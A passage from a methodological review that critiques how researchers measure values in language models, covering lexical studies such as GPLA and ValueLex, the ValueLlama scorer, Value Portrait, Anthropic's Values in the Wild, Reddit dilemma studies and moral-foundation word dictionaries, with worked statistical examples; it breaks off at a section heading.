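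Ye, Zhang and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that Kaleido works, but both describe lists written by GPT-4, which Kaleido learned from. Three annotators all approved 91 per cent of GPT-4's output, and people noticed a missing value only 0.35 per cent of the time. The mistake may not matter much, because people in another study by Sorensen and colleagues preferred the lists from Kaleido's larger versions to GPT-4's. In either case, the 0.35 per cent is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because crowdworkers could have overlooked missing values.

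The ValueLex words had little influence for their number. ValueLex supplied 745 of the 1,183 distinct terms, even though Ye, Zhang and colleagues had criticised its list for narrow coverage. But its words made up only 4 per cent of the labels when repeats are counted. The filter kept the more frequent of two similar terms, so it would usually have kept Kaleido's word over one from ValueLex.

### How the scoring adds structure

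Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed the scoring method that GPLA uses, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). They trained a small model, ValueLlama, to answer two questions about a perception and a value: whether the value is relevant, and whether the perception supports or opposes it. If the value is relevant and ValueLlama takes a side, then

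score = probability of "supports" − probability of "opposes"

For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a score of 0.85. A subject's score on a value is the average over all the perceptions where that value was relevant.

ValueLlama classified relevance correctly for 90 per cent of 200 questionnaire items and direction for 91.5 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8 and 87.5 per cent. Always answering "supports" would have given the correct direction for 73 per cent of the items. The test appears to have used only items that belonged to the value in question, so it could not show how often ValueLlama labels a value relevant when it isn't. Questionnaire items also state a value more plainly than a paragraph of career advice does.

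GPV's scores for Schwartz's four broad values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with scores from a method that counts value words, in a test on 791 blogs written by people. Ye, Xie and colleagues count it as support for GPV that the correlations are positive, and they show that word counting misreads some passages. They may be right on both points, but correlations this small do little to validate either method.

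For GPLA, the more serious problem is that ValueLlama has already learned to associate certain values with each other. If it scored every sentence about equal treatment as support for both "equity" and "equality", the two scores would match for every subject, and the analysis would put them in one factor whatever the models were like. Ye, Xie and colleagues write that ValueLlama "learns the correlations between different values and exploits them". They count this as a strength, because GPV's scores for models came out closer to Schwartz's circle than questionnaire scores did. But in a study meant to discover how models' values are organised, these learned correlations partly determine the result.

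This worry is realistic because wording alone carries a lot of information about how values are structured. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of survey items recover these dimensions about as well as human data do. GPLA's researchers could reduce the problem by scoring "equity" from one set of answers and "equality" from another, so that a single sentence could not raise both scores.

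### The comparison with Schwartz's values

Ye, Zhang and colleagues base their claim of superiority on several tests, including these:

| Categories | CFI | RMSEA | Accuracy in predicting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four broad values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% ± 16 |
| GPLA's five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% ± 9 |

All three fit the data poorly by the usual standards, which are a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08. GPLA has the best CFI but the worst RMSEA, so the ranking depends on the index.

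The test was also uneven. The researchers had an embedding model assign each GPLA word to the Schwartz value nearest in meaning, rather than using Schwartz's own items, so "evidence-based" and "accessibility" had to be placed in a scheme that was not designed for them. By contrast, they derived GPLA's own factors from correlations among these same words, after removing words that fitted poorly.

The GPLA study kept half of its data for testing. But if the researchers split the subjects at random, the same 33 models and 21 instructions appear in both halves. Half of the 693 subjects was also too few to provide the five subjects per value that they wanted, so they resampled the data, which repeats subjects without adding information.

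In the safety test, a simple classifier predicted which of two models scores higher on a safety benchmark, so random guessing would be right half the time. GPLA's lead of six points over Schwartz's four broad values is smaller than the spread of either result. The earlier GPV experiment, whose set-up the researchers followed, had only 17 models. With so few models, extra predictors can make the classifier less accurate, which is probably why Schwartz's ten values did worse than the four broad values that summarise them. GPLA's lead over the ten may be partly due to its having half as many predictors.

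The GPV experiment had already reached 86 per cent with the best of four existing theories, so GPLA's 87 per cent is barely an improvement. Hofstede's cultural dimensions predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did in that experiment, so Schwartz's theory was not the strongest available comparison for GPLA.

The test also probably does not measure predictive validity, because the researchers scored the models' values from answers to prompts from the same benchmark that produced the safety scores. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon earns a good safety score, and its refusal also looks like rule-following, so the two scores measure nearly the same behaviour. Schwartz's cooperation game was a harder test because the behaviour being predicted was separate from the survey.

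In a third test, the researchers trained a model toward a target expressed in each set of categories. The model trained with GPLA's categories scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness, compared with −1.40 and 2.13 for the one trained with Schwartz's ten values. The researchers give no spread for these figures, and the difference in helpfulness is tiny.

### Subjects made from Schwartz's list

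The 693 subjects differ largely because the researchers gave them different instructions. Of the 21 instructions, one says only that the model is a helpful assistant, 19 describe the values in Schwartz's refined theory, and one is about animal welfare. These are the "value anchors" that Rozen and colleagues had used to make models reproduce Schwartz's circle. In all, 660 of the subjects had instructions about what to value.

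Suppose the 33 models were identical and all scored 0 on both "adventure" and "boldness". One instruction describes an assistant that desires an exciting life. If it raised both scores to 1 in the 33 subjects that received it, the two values would correlate perfectly across all 693 subjects, even though the models did not differ. Another instruction, which describes an assistant that desires to obey all rules and laws, could make "legality" correlate with "order" in the same way. Given these instructions, it is not surprising that risk-taking and rule-following came out as factors.

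Most of the factors resemble something in Schwartz's scheme. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security and 0.58 with stimulation, social responsibility at 0.65 with benevolence, and self-competence at 0.66 with achievement. The instructions that assigned values to the models might have been expected to favor Schwartz's categories in the comparison, which makes their poor fit more notable, though the rough matching of words to values could explain it. The factors mainly show how models change when someone assigns them values. Only the 33 default subjects could show how models differ without such instructions, and that is far too few for an analysis of 123 values.

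Rationality is the exception. No instruction mentions logic or evidence, and the factor's correlation with each of Schwartz's ten values is below 0.5. ValueLex used quite different methods and also found a large group of words about accuracy and knowledge. These results are the best evidence that a lexicon built from models' words can include something that a theory of human values lacks. Ye, Zhang and colleagues connect the factor with models being more rational than people in many situations. It may simply reflect the work of an assistant, which people judge by whether its answers are correct.

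### What the list leaves out

The 92 published values do not include filial piety, face, loyalty, sanctity, family or religion. The nearest entries are "respect", "tradition" and "cultural preservation". Some of the missing words may be among the 31 values outside the factors, but those values do not count toward a model's five scores.

Face is the most surprising absence. One of the 21 instructions asks for an assistant that wants to protect its public image and avoid being shamed, so 33 subjects were assigned face as their value. Their answers can appear only under other headings, perhaps "recognition", which is a case of distortion.

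Loyalty could have entered the list through ValueLex, where base models named it, or through Kaleido, which produced it for the situation "Gambling with my boss". Unless Kaleido rarely used the word for these texts, loyalty must have been dropped in favor of a more frequent near-synonym or because it did not load clearly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues justify keeping the more frequent word on the grounds that frequency indicates priority. But frequency also depends on the topics of the texts, and career advice and answers to unsafe requests offer few occasions to mention what people owe their parents.

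This kind of omission is easier to repair than it is in a questionnaire. ValueLlama accepts any value name, so a researcher could enter "filial piety" and score the existing answers again. But the researcher would still have to think of adding it, and lexical methods were supposed to remove that dependence. Chinese speakers would also need to check that ValueLlama's scores for filial piety match their understanding of it.

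Ye, Zhang and colleagues do offer evidence of broad coverage. They took 512 real conversations between people and models and found that each involved at least six of the 123 values in the lexicon, and 47.6 (39 per cent) on average. Schwartz's ten values covered only 93 per cent of the conversations. Perhaps people's conversations are that rich in values, but ValueLlama may instead be attaching labels too freely. The sample included requests for short sentences about various jobs, and it is hard to see dozens of values in those.

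The comparison with Schwartz's ten values is inconclusive, because a longer list matches more conversations by chance. If each of ten labels had an independent 23 per cent chance of matching a conversation, about 93 per cent of conversations would match at least one. With 123 such labels, practically every conversation would. A better check would score conversations that involve few values, such as questions about software errors, to see whether the number of matching labels drops to near zero. The researchers left such conversations out of the sample.

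### Similar meanings and similar effects

ValueLex uses similarity of meaning to form its groups, and GPLA uses it to remove duplicates. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether values with similar descriptions also behave alike when developers train a model. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each training run changed the model's choices on all 66.

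The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of 0.05 with how much training on one value affected the other. For each value, the researchers then compared the model's internal activity on responses that supported the value with its activity on responses that opposed it. When they used these comparisons to measure the similarity between values, the correlation with the training effects rose to 0.45, where the highest achievable was about 0.89.

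This is a problem for ValueLex, which grouped different words by meaning. It matters less for GPLA's filter, because Liu and colleagues removed duplicates first and so did not test near-synonyms, the words for which similarity of meaning should work best.

Liu and colleagues then used the internal patterns to sort 266 values from the list Huang, Durmus and colleagues compiled from Claude's conversations. They obtained four groups: attunement (caring for the user's relationships and emotional growth), rigor, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. These groups matched the training effects better than two existing schemes, one of which drew on theories of human values including Schwartz's. The result supports building categories from models, and one of the groups again concerns careful reasoning. However, the 266 values still came from a list of words, so sorting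 them by internal patterns can't add a value that the list lacks.

### Newer models and other languages

No model in either lexical study is newer than 2024. ValueLex used models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and some older versions of GPT-3. GPLA's newest models were GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, and 25 of its 33 models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers have since changed how they train assistants, so the five factors may not describe current models. No independent team appears to have repeated either study on newer models.

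Researchers still use Schwartz's categories, partly because they come with human data. Zhang and colleagues scored 106 models on his ten dimensions and used the same dimensions to sort survey respondents into five types. The rarest type, with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction, made up about 10.5 per cent of respondents. GPLA lacks comparable human scores, so nobody can yet say whether a model's score on its risk-taking factor is high by human standards. Researchers could collect those scores with GPV, which can score text written by people.

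GPLA and GPV have also been limited to English, and neither lexical study seems to have been repeated in another language. The closest successor is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, which reduced 339 value labels to four axes across 20 languages. The axes captured 15 per cent of the variation. The Decoder pointed out that a Claude model assigned the labels to other Claude models' replies.

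*VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes how to collect 10,000 value-laden passages in each language from web text, but it sorts them under Schwartz's 19 values. Its extension to Buddhist ethics starts from a selected list of terms such as non-attachment and karma. Both designs widen the range of texts but fix the categories in advance. A multilingual GPLA would need a value generator that can name *xiao* in Chinese text without first turning it into "respect".

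## Items taken from people and from conversations

Test makers can draw items from what people write instead of from theories or word lists. Buchtel and colleagues, for example, asked students for examples of immoral acts. With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance which values exist. But before an item such as a letter to an advice column can be scored, someone has to label the values it involves, and those labels often come from a different source than the letter.

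Four studies of language models use material from people or from conversations. *Value Portrait* has models rate replies to real questions. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the morals that people and models draw from the same stories. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, looked for the values that Anthropic's model Claude expresses when people use it. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, asked three models to choose between the options in dilemmas from Reddit.

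| Study | Content | Labels | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value Portrait* | Questions from people, replies from GPT-4o | Raters' own scores on Schwartz's ten values | English |
| Wu and Piper | Morals written by people and by models | GPT-4o and Gemini, using Schwartz's ten values | 14 languages |
| Huang and colleagues | Conversations between Claude and its users | Claude | Several languages, with labels in English |
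| Chen and colleagues | Dilemmas posted on Reddit | GPT-4o | English |

In every one of these studies, a language model supplied part of the content, all of the labels, or both.

### How much of the content is people's own

The 104 questions in *Value Portrait* came from a pool of more than a million. A quarter are from Reddit, a quarter from the advice column Dear Abby and half from two collections of chats with models. To narrow the pool, the researchers had a small version of GPT-4o estimate how many values each question could involve. Chat questions needed at least seven values in one collection and ten in the other. These thresholds would have excluded a question that matters a great deal to one value and little to the rest.

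GPT-4o also wrote the replies, five for each question. At first the researchers told it to answer as a person guided by one value. Of 80 such replies, only nine appealed to the people who held the intended value. To express power, for example, GPT-4o advised a lonely person to cultivate influential circles, which the researchers found forced. They then asked for five different and polarising opinions without naming any value. The people who rated the replies could agree or disagree with the opinions GPT-4o wrote, but they couldn't add their own.

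Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated every summary into the other 13 languages. Three readers of each version wrote the story's moral in their own words, which gave 588 morals, and GPT-4o corrected the grammar. The researchers also replaced about 12 per cent of the morals because they looked too much like a model's work. Replacing them could exaggerate the difference between people and models, but the main comparisons came out the same way when the discarded morals were included.

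Huang and colleagues studied the conversations closest to ordinary use. They drew 700,000 from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Users chose the topics, and the researchers looked for Claude's values in what it wrote. Chen and colleagues used 5,728 Reddit posts from an earlier dataset, in which each post had been reduced to two options, each with benefits and drawbacks. More than half came from a forum for advice from women, and almost a third from one about careers.

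### Using the raters' values as labels

Labelling usually means asking a reader which value a text expresses, but *Value Portrait* labels a reply by the kind of people who agree with it. The researchers correlated the raters' six-point ratings of each reply with their scores on Schwartz's 21-item portrait questionnaire. Suppose five people rate one reply:

| Rater | Benevolence score | Power score | Rating of the reply |
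|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6 |
| C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation, which the study used, compares only the rank orders. If D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of raters, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

For benevolence, four raters' places differ by one between the two rankings and the fifth rater's place is the same, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For power, D is 30 and the correlation is −0.5. This reply would count as an item for benevolence.

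The study had about 46 raters per reply and required a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3. One reply to the step-parent who made a boy finish his video game suggests letting him face the natural consequences of quitting. Raters' agreement with this reply correlated at 0.32 with benevolence, −0.32 with achievement and −0.11 with conformity. Among these raters, agreement was more closely related to kindness and success than to obedience.

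Some labels are harder to believe. Another reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. Agreement with it correlated at 0.49 with achievement, 0.37 with power and −0.34 with benevolence, although most readers would probably connect it with benevolence. A model that agrees with this advice therefore scores higher on achievement and power. Perhaps ambitious people do think of their existing contacts first, but readers would be unlikely to guess that from the text.

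Chance is another possible explanation. With 46 raters, two unrelated sets of scores will correlate beyond ±0.3 about 4 per cent of the time. The study tested 520 replies against ten values, or 5,200 pairs, so roughly 220 pairs would pass that threshold even if no reply were related to any value. The actual number was 549. Most of these correlations are probably real, but up to two in five could be due to chance, and finding out which would take a second group of raters.

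The researchers point out that the labels follow Schwartz's circle. When a reply correlated in the same direction with two values, those values were 1.6 steps apart on average, compared with 3.5 steps when the directions were opposite. Chance could still produce this pattern, because the raters' own value scores already follow the circle. A reply that happens to correlate with power will tend to correlate with achievement too.

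Older labels did poorly when checked with the same method. The researchers took 20 items from each of two datasets, ValueNet (labelled by people) and FULCRA (labelled partly by machine), and had 40 people respond to each item. Only one ValueNet label and two FULCRA labels matched a value that correlated with the responses. The researchers blame the annotators' biases and stereotypes. But 20 items per dataset is a small sample, and about half of the items correlated with no value. The labels and the correlations also measure different things, so a reader can be right that a sentence expresses concern for others even if caring people are no more likely than anyone else to agree with it.

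### What 44 models scored

To score a model, *Value Portrait* has it rate the replies as people did, averages its ratings for those tied to a value and applies Schwartz's usual correction for its overall average. A model that averages 4.6 on the benevolence replies and 3.9 overall gets 0.7 for benevolence. The researchers used six prompts, three of which reversed the order of the answer options. These are the scores of five of the models on six of the values:

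| Model | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.53 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.79 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.65 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

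Most of the 44 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, ranked benevolence, security and self-direction near the top and tradition, power and achievement near the bottom. Versions trained to reason step by step scored higher on benevolence (0.95 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up from 0.65). Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to have flat profiles. They may have no clear preferences, or they may give nearly every reply the same rating, which the subtraction turns into zeros.

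The scores also depend on how good the replies are. Suppose the average person rates the benevolence replies 4.5 and the power replies 3, only because the benevolence replies contain better advice. A model that gave the same ratings would then seem to value benevolence and reject power. Subtracting the average human rating of each reply from the model's rating would remove this effect.

In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to value benevolence, but its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But its benevolence score was already high, and some of the replies may have the wrong label, so the result could reflect the test as much as the model.

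### Comparing texts without labels

Researchers can delay using labels by comparing texts directly. Wu and Piper turned each moral into an embedding and measured how similar the morals for the same story were. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only about 0.01, so nearly all the variation was between individuals rather than languages.

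Within a language, people's morals were closer to those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash than to each other. Across languages, however, most of the seven models varied less than people did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". Wu and Piper interpret the lower variation as a loss of cultural diversity. But GPT-4o answering in 14 languages is more like one person answering 14 times than like 14 people. Individuals differ almost as much within a language as between languages, so one respondent from any culture would be expected to vary less than a group.

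In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers preferred those written by GPT-4o to those written by people, including people who shared their language and region. When both morals were written by people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own background. Training a model on such choices could therefore move it toward the common answer despite this slight preference.

A similarity score shows that two morals differ but not which values they differ on. To find that out, Wu and Piper had to label the morals, so they asked GPT-4o and Gemini which of Schwartz's ten values each one expressed. This sorted the free-text morals into the same categories a questionnaire uses.

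### When a model names the values

Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and label every value the assistant had shown, using one to four words per value and no preset list. It produced four labels per conversation on average and 3,307 different labels in total. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3).

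These figures depend on the instructions given to Claude. The prompt told it to count values that the assistant implied through its choices, including any of the user's values that the assistant helped to achieve. In one example, a user asked for a shorter title for a product page selling fake desserts. The assistant supplied one, and Claude credited it with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When a stricter prompt told Claude to count only stated values, it found none in the same exchange. Across the conversations, values such as intellectual honesty (2.6 per cent) and harm prevention (0.9 per cent) became prominent under the stricter prompt.

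It is also hard to tell whose value a text expresses. If Claude writes a prayer for a user, Huang and colleagues' method may count religious devotion as one of Claude's values. They acknowledge that the method blurs the difference between writing a prayer and endorsing it.

Huang and colleagues then grouped the labels using embeddings and k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by how close their embeddings are. A smaller Claude model named the groups, and people edited the names. They repeated this to get 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to the 2,288 values that GPT-4o had named in the Reddit dilemmas and ended with four groups: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection.

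In both studies, the researchers chose the number of groups at the top, and a formula set the sizes of the levels between:

groups at one level / groups at the level below = (groups at the top / values at the bottom)^(1 / (levels − 1))

If 2,288 values are sorted into four levels with four groups at the top, each level should have about 12% as many groups as the one below, or roughly 276, 33 and 4. After merging near-duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 175, 33 and 4. The final four closely match Schwartz's four broad values. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their categories, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose the number four. GPT-4o named the groups and has learned Schwartz's theory well, which may be why two of the names contain his words "benevolence" and "security".

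### How far people accepted the labels

The researchers asked people to check a sample of the labels:

| Labels | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's values in 80 conversations | Six reviewers | 98.8% acceptable |
| Users' values in 80 conversations | Six reviewers | 93.8% acceptable |
| Values behind 800 options in dilemmas | Two of the researchers | 92% accepted by both |
| Sorting of 458 values into four groups | Two of the researchers | 92.4% agreement |

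The first two rows are from Huang and colleagues, who did not test whether two reviewers would agree with each other. Chen and colleagues did, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers agreed on 92.4 per cent of the values when sorting them into four groups. Chance would produce agreement on about 27 per cent, so kappa is (0.924 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.90. Where the researchers agreed, the clustering matched them 96.7 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.83 for the labels on the options.

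The sorting test is the strictest of these, because the researchers assigned the values themselves. In the other checks, people saw the model's label and reasoning and judged whether they were appropriate, which is a much easier test to pass. A reviewer who accepts "commitment" for a dilemma about an unhappy marriage might accept "loyalty" or "stability" just as readily. High acceptance therefore doesn't mean that another labeller would choose the same words or find the same number of distinct values.

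Wu and Piper show how much results can depend on the labeller. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on 85.3 per cent of their yes-or-no labels, but two labellers who usually answer no will agree often. GPT-4o labelled 35.9 per cent of the 588 human morals (about 211) as expressing none of Schwartz's ten values, while Gemini labelled only 4.8 per cent (about 28) that way. No person checked which model's labels were more accurate.

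### What a fixed list would have missed

Both labellers found that people's morals fell outside Schwartz's values far more often than models' morals, of which they placed 2.6 and 0.1 per cent outside. One human moral in the study was "Fate always finds you", and another was that many unexpected things happen in life despite careful planning. These are lessons about how the world works that are hard to place under any of the ten values, and a questionnaire would not have collected them.

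But part of the difference may come from the instructions. Wu and Piper asked people for the story's central lesson, but told the models to give a moral reflecting values "important and widely accepted" in their assigned culture. That instruction would probably lead models to name popular, recognisable values. The models did express common values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often.

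The conversations add values related to an assistant's work. Epistemic values, such as logical coherence and historical accuracy, made up 22.2 per cent of all the values Claude expressed, and few theories of human values include them. GPLA and ValueLex found similar groups of values using models' own words, so this result doesn't depend on one method. Huang and colleagues also recorded values as they appear in particular settings, such as patient autonomy in medicine, learner autonomy in teaching and team autonomy at work. Claude mentioned healthy boundaries unusually often when users asked about relationships.

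Their list also includes filial piety by name, which Schwartz's questionnaire and GPLA's published factors do not. But it is one of thousands of rare labels. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or about 120 of the 308,210. To protect users' privacy, the researchers also removed anything found in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values are missing. When the values are combined into five groups, filial piety has no separate score.

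Which values get a label depends on the vocabulary of the model that names them. Huang and colleagues included conversations in languages other than English but summarised all values in short English phrases, which they acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures. As with GPLA, *xiao* in a Chinese conversation could be labelled "respect".

The value labels in *Value Portrait* come from raters' responses rather than from the wording of the items, so they depend on who the raters are. All of them took the survey in English, and about 60 per cent were white, 28 per cent Black or African American, and barely 2 per cent East, South or South-East Asian. The researchers argue that this matters less than in an opinion poll, because they use the link between a person's values and answers rather than the answers themselves. Their argument holds only if that link is the same everywhere. Agreeing that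 a son should move home to look after his father might go with benevolence among British raters and with conformity among Chinese ones, or the reverse. Checking would require raters from both countries.

### Why the studies disagree about benevolence

In *Value Portrait*, GPT-4o ranks benevolence first or nearly first. In the Reddit dilemmas, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all rank Benevolence & Connection last. Chen and colleagues conclude that models favour self-development over care for relationships, and warn that the models' advice could make people's values more uniform.

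Chen and colleagues measured a model's preference for each value with a winning rate, which is how often the model chose an option tied to that value over one tied to another value, averaged across the other values. If a model chose growth over connection in 60 per cent of the dilemmas between the two, over security in 55 per cent and over achievement in 50 per cent, growth would have a winning rate of 0.55. GPT-4o and Gemini both had a higher winning rate for Exploration & Growth than for Benevolence & Connection, by 0.125 and 0.199 respectively. Reversing the order of the options left 92.5 per cent of choices unchanged, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the result.

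A better explanation is that "benevolence" means different things in the two studies. The Reddit category includes commitment and "Perseverance in Love", which often conflict with security in the relationship forums. If someone asks whether to stay with a partner who frightens them, staying could count as benevolence and leaving as security. A model that advises leaving would then score lower on benevolence, though many people would call its advice caring. This is another case of the jingle fallacy, here involving a label that GPT-4o produced and the researchers approved.

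The choice of dilemmas also affects the result. GPT-4o's gap between growth and connection was 0.34 in the friendship forum but only 0.07 in the forum for advice from women, so a dataset with more posts about friendship would have made the same model look less caring. Chen and colleagues compared the models with an even split between values rather than with human answers, so it is unknown whether people would have chosen connection more often in the same dilemmas.

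Conversations have a similar problem, because users bring different requests to different models. Huang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people used Opus more for academic and creative writing. Opus resisted in 7.9 per cent of creative writing conversations, compared with 9.4 per cent in the mostly Sonnet sample, and in no software development conversations. The overall difference may therefore come largely from what people asked for.

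Labelling the same texts with several methods would separate the effect of the content from the effect of the labels. Anyone can do this with the dilemmas Chen and colleagues published, which come with the labels and the models' choices. Anthropic released its list of values and how often each occurred, but the conversations behind it are private, so outsiders can't relabel them.

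## Scoring text by counting moral words

Researchers can also label texts with a moral dictionary, using a computer to count how many words in a text fall into each moral category. No person or model has to read the text, and anyone who runs the same dictionary over it gets the same score and can see which words produced it. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues call this the most popular way to detect moral foundations automatically, but they found that it often works poorly.

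### Four English dictionaries

The best-known dictionaries all use the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, but their makers found the words in different ways:

| Dictionary | Size | Source of the words | Information for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | about 600 | Experts | Foundation |
| Version 2.0 | about 2,100 | Experts' words and their neighbours in meaning | Foundation |
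| MoralStrength | about 1,000 | The first dictionary and similar words | Strength, from crowd ratings |
| Extended dictionary | about 3,200 | News passages that lay people marked | A probability for each foundation |

Published sizes for the first dictionary vary because many of its entries are stems. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* reports 156 whole words and 168 stems, one of which covers both "venerating" and "veneration". The version that Nguyen and colleagues used has the stems expanded into whole words, for a total of 591 words.

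For version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, researchers started with typical words for each foundation, used embeddings to find words with similar meanings, and checked the results by hand. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, the average category grew from about 32 words to about 210. Both versions treat "hurt" and "kill" as equally strong signs of the care foundation. MoralStrength, a lexicon described in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), instead rates how strongly each word relates to its foundation.

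The extended dictionary relies on hundreds of online annotators. Each looked for one moral foundation in news articles, mostly about politics, and highlighted the passages that expressed it. A word's probability for care is the fraction of the times annotators looking for care saw the word and highlighted it. For "suffer", this probability was 0.32.

The three dictionaries share few words. The first two have 281 words in common, less than half of the first dictionary, and 89.5 per cent of the words in the extended dictionary are in neither of the others. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the 88 words that all three contain. Only six of these are under sanctity: "sacred", "church", "clean", "dirty", "disease" and "integrity".

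Each way of choosing words also introduces its own errors. The experts behind version 2.0 put "father" under authority and "mother" under care, which builds a stereotype into the scores. The extended dictionary's highest-scoring words include "pocket" and "drivers" for care and "swamp" for sanctity, probably because they appeared in passages that annotators considered moral for other reasons.

### From words to a score

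The first two dictionaries use the share of words matched:

score = matching words / all words in the text

The extended dictionary adds up probabilities:

score = sum of the matching words' probabilities / number of matching words

Version 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "suffer" under care, so the sentence "She would not let her father suffer" scores 1/7, or 0.14, on each foundation. Changing "father" to "mother" raises the care score to 0.29 and lowers authority to 0, although the daughter's concern is the same. Deleting "not" from the original sentence makes her callous but raises the care score to 0.17, because the sentence is shorter. Scoring virtues and vices separately, as some researchers do, wouldn't help here, since "suffer" has the same label with or without "not".

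If "suffer" is the only word in the sentence that the extended dictionary lists, the care score is 0.32. If "father" were also listed, with a probability of 0.10 for care, the score would fall to 0.21. A 700-word essay in which "suffer" was the only match would also score 0.32, because this rule excludes words that don't match. The first rule would give the essay about 0.001.

A long text will rarely have only one match in the extended dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues ran the dictionaries on 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts. The number of matches correlated with post length at 0.59 for the first dictionary, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extended one. The last figure means that the extended dictionary matches a similar proportion of the words in almost every post, so many of its entries must be everyday words. Dividing the number of matches by post length removed these correlations,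 but a single word could still decide the result. One 140-word post was classified as being about authority because it contained the word "refuse".

Word counting has more trouble with a sentence that describes a wrong without naming it. Psychologists have written short scenarios that each violate one moral foundation. One of the fairness scenarios describes a politician who uses federal tax money to extend his house. Most readers would call this corrupt, but the scenario contains no word like "unfair", "cheat" or "fraud", so a dictionary of such words gives it a fairness score of 0. The extended dictionary might give it a higher score if words like "federal" or "tax" often appeared in the passages its annotators highlighted. But that score would come from the topic, so a sentence about an honest tax return could get it too.

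### Agreement with human coders

To check a dictionary, researchers compare its results with labels from people who read the texts. Suppose human coders find that 20 out of 100 sentences concern fairness. A dictionary flags ten sentences, and eight of them are among the coders' 20. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are correct, here 8/10 or 0.8. Recall is the share of relevant sentences that the dictionary finds, here 8/20 or 0.4. F1 combines the two:

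F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.6, because F1 stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. A program that flagged 20 sentences at random would have an expected precision and recall of 0.2, and so an F1 of about 0.2. An F1 of 0.2 is therefore no better than guessing when a fifth of the texts belong to the category, but it would be well above chance if only one text in 50 did.

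F1 requires a cut-off score above which a text counts as about fairness. Nguyen and colleagues avoided choosing one by measuring how often a text with a given foundation scored higher than a text without it. On this measure, called AUC, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. They tested several methods on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled. Word counting improved with each newer dictionary but did worse than a simple classifier trained on labelled texts, which scored 0.76 to 0.81. Mformer, a language model they trained for the task, scored 0.83 to 0.85.

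The comparison somewhat favours Mformer, which was trained on other texts from the same three collections. The extended dictionary also had an advantage on the news sentences, because their labels came from the annotations used to build it. A fairer test used four collections that were not in Mformer's training data. One contained short rules of behaviour, such as advice to temper honesty with compassion. On these rules, word counting was often barely better than chance, while Mformer scored between 0.70 and 0.80.

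The choice of method can also change a study's conclusions. An earlier study used version 2.0 to analyze Reddit posts about family and marriage and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty was prominent. Wang and Inbar report a similar problem in research on American political texts, where the links between ideology and moral language were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary researchers used.

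### When a listed word counts against its category

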